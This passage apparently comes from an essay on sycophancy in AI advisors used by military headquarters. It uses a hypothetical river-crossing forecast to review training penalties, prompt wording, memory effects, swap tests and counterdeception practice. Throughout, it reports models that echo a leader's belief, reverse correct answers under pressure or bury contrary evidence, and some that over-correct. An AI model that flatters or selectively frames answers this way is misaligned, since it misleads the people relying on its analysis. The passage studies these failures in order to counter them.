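It is less clear that the *Science* results apply. Someone who hears that he behaved well in a quarrel has his self-image at stake, but a general who hears a forecast about a river crossing may not, at least not in the same way. He could once he has defended the northern plan in front of his superiors. The size of the effect at a headquarters is even harder to predict, because the effect was about half as large in real disputes as in the most responsive group of imagined ones, and a headquarters differs from both.

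A staff can protect a general from his advisor, since a good intelligence officer may have read the raw reports and be willing to argue. But a staff can also make the advisor's repetition of the general's own view look like several opinions. Suppose three officers separately consult the same advisor, each using guidance that states the general's view, and each reports that the analysis supports the north. If the general treats these as three independent and honest assessments, he multiplies his odds by 4.5 three times and goes from 70% to 99.5%. If the advisor gives all three officers the same answer for the same reason, he should only go to 77%, the same as if he had heard it once.

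## Keeping the leader's belief out of the analysis

The general's three officers would have helped him more if they had left his view out of their prompts. A headquarters could adopt that rule immediately. Only a developer can train a model to give the general's view the right weight, but such a model would also protect him when somebody broke the rule.

### Changing what training rewards

Preference tuning makes a model more sycophantic when agreeing answers earn more reward, so Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for those answers. They make the penalty just large enough that tuning doesn't increase agreement with false beliefs:

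penalty = (1/β) × ln(A ÷ C)

Here A is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and C is the same average over correcting answers. If C is larger than A, the penalty is zero. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The penalty is then 0.5, and a model that agreed 40% of the time before tuning still agrees 40% of the time afterwards. Without the penalty, that rate would rise to 64% when β is 2. In the earlier example with a few exceptionally well-written agreeing answers, the penalty is zero when β is 0.5 and about 1 when β is 2, so a developer who raises β has to recalculate it. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction meeting their condition changes the tuned model less.

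The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false. A developer can collect such cases from history or medicine, but nobody can label the general's forecast true or false until the enemy crosses the river. The correction also doesn't reduce the agreement the model had before tuning, which is 40% in this example. It requires a program that detects agreement, and if the program misses selective framing, the model could learn to avoid the words "you're right" and instead move any mention of the fuel trucks to the last paragraph. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports that an earlier penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy in several open models.

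Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained a model without needing to know who is right. For each of 800 questions, they prepared two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers, and recorded what the model said after reading each one. They then added a user who claimed authority and asserted the same answer whichever set the model had read. They rewarded the model for staying close to what it had said about the same evidence before the user was added. Half the time the user contradicted the evidence, as the general contradicts the photograph of the fuel trucks. A model that stuck to one answer would do badly, because the answer it has to match changes with the evidence.

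In a small Mistral model, this training reduced the effect of pressure on opinion questions by 40%, by the researchers' measure, and increased the effect of the evidence by 46%. On a separate test, in which users suggested wrong answers, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points across the models. The gains are less impressive in absolute terms, since the Mistral model's score for whether its answers under pressure still implied its original ones rose only from 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also treats all evidence as genuine, so a model that learns to follow the reports instead of the general will also follow reports based on decoys.

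Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reward a model for answers that are more common than it predicted. The model answers a question many times, each time predicting how its other answers will be split. Suppose 60% of the answers are "north" and 40% are "south", but every prediction was 75% "north" and 25% "south". "South" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "north" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, so training favours "south" even though it is the minority answer. A second term rewards accurate predictions. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that the model reversed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method needs no correct answers to learn from, though it uses considerably more computing power than methods that do. But it only draws out what the model already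 believes, so if the decoys have convinced the model, it will state that false belief more reliably.

Any of these methods might simply make a model less likely to change its answer, even when given good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compares how often models adopt an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable, including cases where the model was first wrong and the new answer was correct. Models that followed users less also tended to follow reliable sources less, and remedies for sycophancy tended to reduce both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* suggests this is because the two behaviours rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Attempts to separate them produced modest gains that varied between models. Before buying a model advertised as resistant to sycophancy, an armed force should therefore check that the model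 still changes its estimate when given a good new report.

### Leaving the general's view out of the question

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy. It found that models were less sycophantic in response to questions than to statements, and more sycophantic as users sounded more certain. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered it reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The captain at the river should therefore phrase his request as a question and delete the line of planning guidance containing "north".

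He also has to keep the general's view out of the assistant's memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that when a model had first answered wrongly and stored notes about the user contained the right answer, the model switched to that answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions. The same memory can also supply a general's mistake. A new session with memory switched off avoids this, though it can't undo the general's influence on where the drones flew.

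If the general withholds his view, the advisor may miss something he knows that the reports don't contain. The staff can make up for most of this by getting the advisor's estimate first, which the general can then adjust for what he knows. Suppose the advisor puts the north at 33%, or odds of 0.5, and the general has heard a remark from a foreign diplomat that he thinks favours the north by 2 to 1. He doubles the odds to 1, or 50%. He could also have the remark entered as a report, with its source but without his conclusion, so that the advisor can weigh it like any other evidence.

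### Asking under opposite beliefs

The captain can check his own advisor by swapping "north" and "south" in what he tells it about the general's view. He opens three new sessions, gives each the same reports, and asks for the probability of a northern attack. In one he mentions no view. In the other two he writes that the general is certain of the north or certain of the south, and adds that the general has read only these reports, so that his view isn't new evidence. Suppose the captain tries this with two advisors and gets these answers:

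| What the captain writes | First advisor: north | Second advisor: north |
|---|---|---|
| No view | 33% | 78% |
| The general is certain of the north | 67% | 80% |
| The general is certain of the south | 11% | 76% |

The first advisor always favours the site the general expects. Its odds on a northern attack are 0.5 when it isn't told his view, 2 when he expects the north and 0.125 when he expects the south, so his opinion multiplies or divides the odds by 4. If the captain had sent only the second prompt, he would have reported a 67% chance of a northern attack, and the general would have mistaken his own opinion for analysis. The captain should use the 33% from the prompt that leaves out the general's view.

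The general's opinion changes the second advisor's odds by a factor of only about 1.1, so it doesn't explain the advisor's answer. But the enemy is coming in the south, so the decoys have misled this advisor, and the test can't detect that. The captain should also run each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary and a gap of four points could be chance.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They divided how often a model gave an answer when the user leaned towards it by how often it gave the same answer when the user leaned away, then took the base-10 logarithm. A model that answers "north" 60% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second scores 0.6. On contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero. The score can be calculated without the correct answers, so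 an armed force could use old intelligence files without knowing how each episode ended.

Telling the models "Do not be sycophantic" did not reliably reduce sycophancy, and it made Llama more sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that had the model identify what the user is suggesting, consider the opposite suggestion, answer from general knowledge, and only then decide. Claude Opus 4.6's score with very certain users fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence when it reasoned this way. But Claude Haiku overcorrected, and an advisor that does this could talk a general out of a correct belief. Its score fell to −0.37, meaning it gave an answer less than half as often when a user who was certain favoured it as when he opposed it.

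A detailed instruction can work better than a bare prohibition. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt that told models how to hold a position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions while remaining warm towards the user. The prompt cut the sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A colder prompt cut the rates further, but the models then often failed to acknowledge what users had said about themselves. A headquarters could probably accept that, as long as officers kept reading the answers.

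It is less clear whether extra reasoning helps. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models could reason before replying, even an uninformative challenge helped them correct their mistakes. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy under pressure by up to 6.4%, and that telling models to check themselves raised it by only 1.6–3.6%. The second study used older models, including Llama 2, which may explain the difference. The captain has less need to settle this question if he never pressures the advisor.

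### Rival explanations and missing evidence

Keeping the general's opinion out of the analysis doesn't stop decoys from misleading the analysts. To guard against decoys, Heuer recommended listing every plausible explanation and asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one. He thought people are bad at coming up with a full set of explanations.

In the river example, the missing explanation is that the enemy is coming in the south and has put decoys in the north. The figures below are invented and assume that the two sightings are independent under each explanation.

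| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of seeing the equipment | Chance of seeing the trucks | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 80% | 10% | 32% |
| South, no decoys | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| South, decoys in the north | 20% | 90% | 50% | 61% |

If the advisor leaves out the last row and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the probability of the north rises from 75% to 83%. The staff could therefore require every assessment to include a row for deception. They should do the multiplication themselves, because Atwell and colleagues found that models' conclusions often don't follow from the models' own probabilities.

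Heuer also advised analysts to ask what they would expect to see but haven't seen. In an experiment he cited, experts received a diagram of the ways a system could fail and didn't notice that some branches were missing. A real northern crossing would need fuel as well as bridges. Suppose the drones would find fuel trucks in the north 70% of the time if the attack were coming there and 20% of the time if the equipment were a decoy. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 30/80, or 0.375, for a real crossing against a decoy, which favours the decoy. The enemy can park dummy fuel trucks there too, but each addition takes effort and gives him another chance to make a mistake.

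### Organising a headquarters against deception

Heuer doubted the more obvious remedies. Collecting more intelligence sometimes helps, but in experiments extra information generally made analysts more confident without making them more accurate. Abraham Ben-Zvi had studied five surprise attacks and found that analysts in each case discounted signs of the attack because it contradicted their assumptions. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer replied that Ben-Zvi had not considered cases in which alarming signs turned out to mean nothing, so following the advice every time would produce more false alarms. Heuer also expected little from warning people about their biases. In one experiment, people remained anchored to their first estimates even after they had seen evidence of the bias and the experimenters had urged them to overcome it. This result is discouraging for Kwik's proposal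 to train military users of AI, if the training is little more than a warning.

He preferred to change how analysts work. For example, he suggested rethinking a problem from the beginning without looking at earlier estimates, although he acknowledged that no experiment had shown people could do this. A language model can do this if the staff start a new session and give it the original reports instead of yesterday's summary.

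For problems too large for one analyst, he suggested a counterdeception staff that would develop the case that the enemy was using deception. His example was the possibility that the Soviet Union was misleading the United States about its missiles. He did not want this staff to become an elite or an official devil's advocate. His only evidence that it could work was an analogy with counter-intelligence officers, who check human sources in a similar way.

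The CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims advised defenders to examine their own assumptions. This follows from Magruder's principle, because if the enemy builds on what the general already believes, those beliefs show which deceptions are likely. A counterdeception staff could find "north" in the planning guidance and ask what the enemy would do to keep the general believing it. They could also run a second advisor that reads the raw reports but never the guidance. Any disagreement between the two advisors would show the staff where to look, but agreement would be less informative, especially if both were copies of the same model.

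Better sources would help more than extra copies. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated fakes are corrupting the online material that military systems rely on, and that soldiers and researchers on the ground should supply structured reports. Krohley writes mainly about understanding civilian populations, but the argument also applies to the woods near the northern site. Another drone would photograph the same dummy equipment, while a scout who got close enough could see that it was plywood. However, getting a scout across a defended river is hard, and a human source can be a double agent.

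### Advisors that argue back

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Woolley and McConnell of the U.S. Army's staff college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" for national security leaders. The skeptic would test competing hypotheses and require a numerical probability instead of phrases like "we feel strongly". Numbers would be useful at the river even without the skeptic, because the staff could compare an advisor's past estimates with what happened and learn how much to trust its agreement.

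Woolley and McConnell report no trial of their AI skeptic. They argue from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the invasion of Iraq, and write that their AI would have dismantled the case that Iraq had banned weapons. But they chose these cases knowing who had been wrong. To judge the AI fairly, we would also need to know how often it would have talked leaders out of good decisions.

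The closest test is Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. People whose chatbot contradicted their guesses found the rule more often than those who used an ordinary chatbot, but only about half as often as those who saw random valid examples. A headquarters could copy the random condition by having the advisor show the general a random sample of the day's reports alongside its summary.

An advisor that always dissents is as uninformative as one that always agrees, but one that dissents automatically only some of the time is still informative, mainly when it agrees. Suppose the honest advisor from the earlier table, which disagrees with 80% of false beliefs and 10% of true ones, is made to disagree automatically half the time. It now disagrees with 90% of false beliefs and 55% of true ones, so the likelihood ratio of its disagreement falls from 8 to about 1.6. The ratio for its agreement stays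 at 4.5, because it never agrees automatically. The general should largely ignore this advisor's objections and pay attention when it agrees, which is the reverse of how he should treat a sycophant.

The staff should therefore ask a devil's advocate for evidence, such as the photograph of the fuel trucks, and not for a verdict.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

The recipients of Whaley's ten leaked war plans were suspicious of the wrong documents. They believed all five fabrications and dismissed four of the five genuine plans, so they were right once in ten cases. Rejecting every plan, as a general who fears deception may be tempted to do, would have made them right five times, and so would believing every plan.

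Ten cases are too few to show that people are always this bad, but there have been other false alarms. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came to make peace. Heuer thought deception appeals to analysts as an explanation because it is orderly, fits a low opinion of the enemy, and can account for almost any evidence.

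The conclusion depends on which evidence is treated as suspect. Suppose the general starts out 80% confident in the north. The bridging equipment has a likelihood ratio of 4 at face value, and the fuel trucks have a ratio of 0.2.

| What the general dismisses as a plant | Probability of the north |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The fuel trucks only | 94% |
| The bridging equipment only | 44% |

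If the general dismisses everything, he returns to what he believed at the start, which is what an enemy following Magruder's principle wants. Dismissing only the trucks is worse. Heuer expected people to make this mistake, because evidence that contradicts a belief looks more suspicious than evidence that supports it. The general benefits only if he distrusts the equipment in particular, and he needs a reason to do that, such as the missing fuel or the scout's report. Heuer compared the problem to a magic show, where the magician uses the audience's alertness to direct their attention.

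An advisor told to "watch for deception" could fail in the same way. If it already expects the north, it may call the trucks a ruse. The captain can test for this by giving it two sets of reports, identical except for swapped sites, and checking whether it doubts the same kind of evidence in both.

Even an advisor that gives the general's opinion the right weight may start from the same mistaken assumption as he does. The foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes forecasts that had sound logic and "virtually unanimous agreement" but turned out completely wrong because one plausible premise was false. At the river, the false premise is that the enemy will take the same route as in the last war. The general remembers that war, and both the advisor and a second advisor that never sees the planning guidance may have read its history in training.
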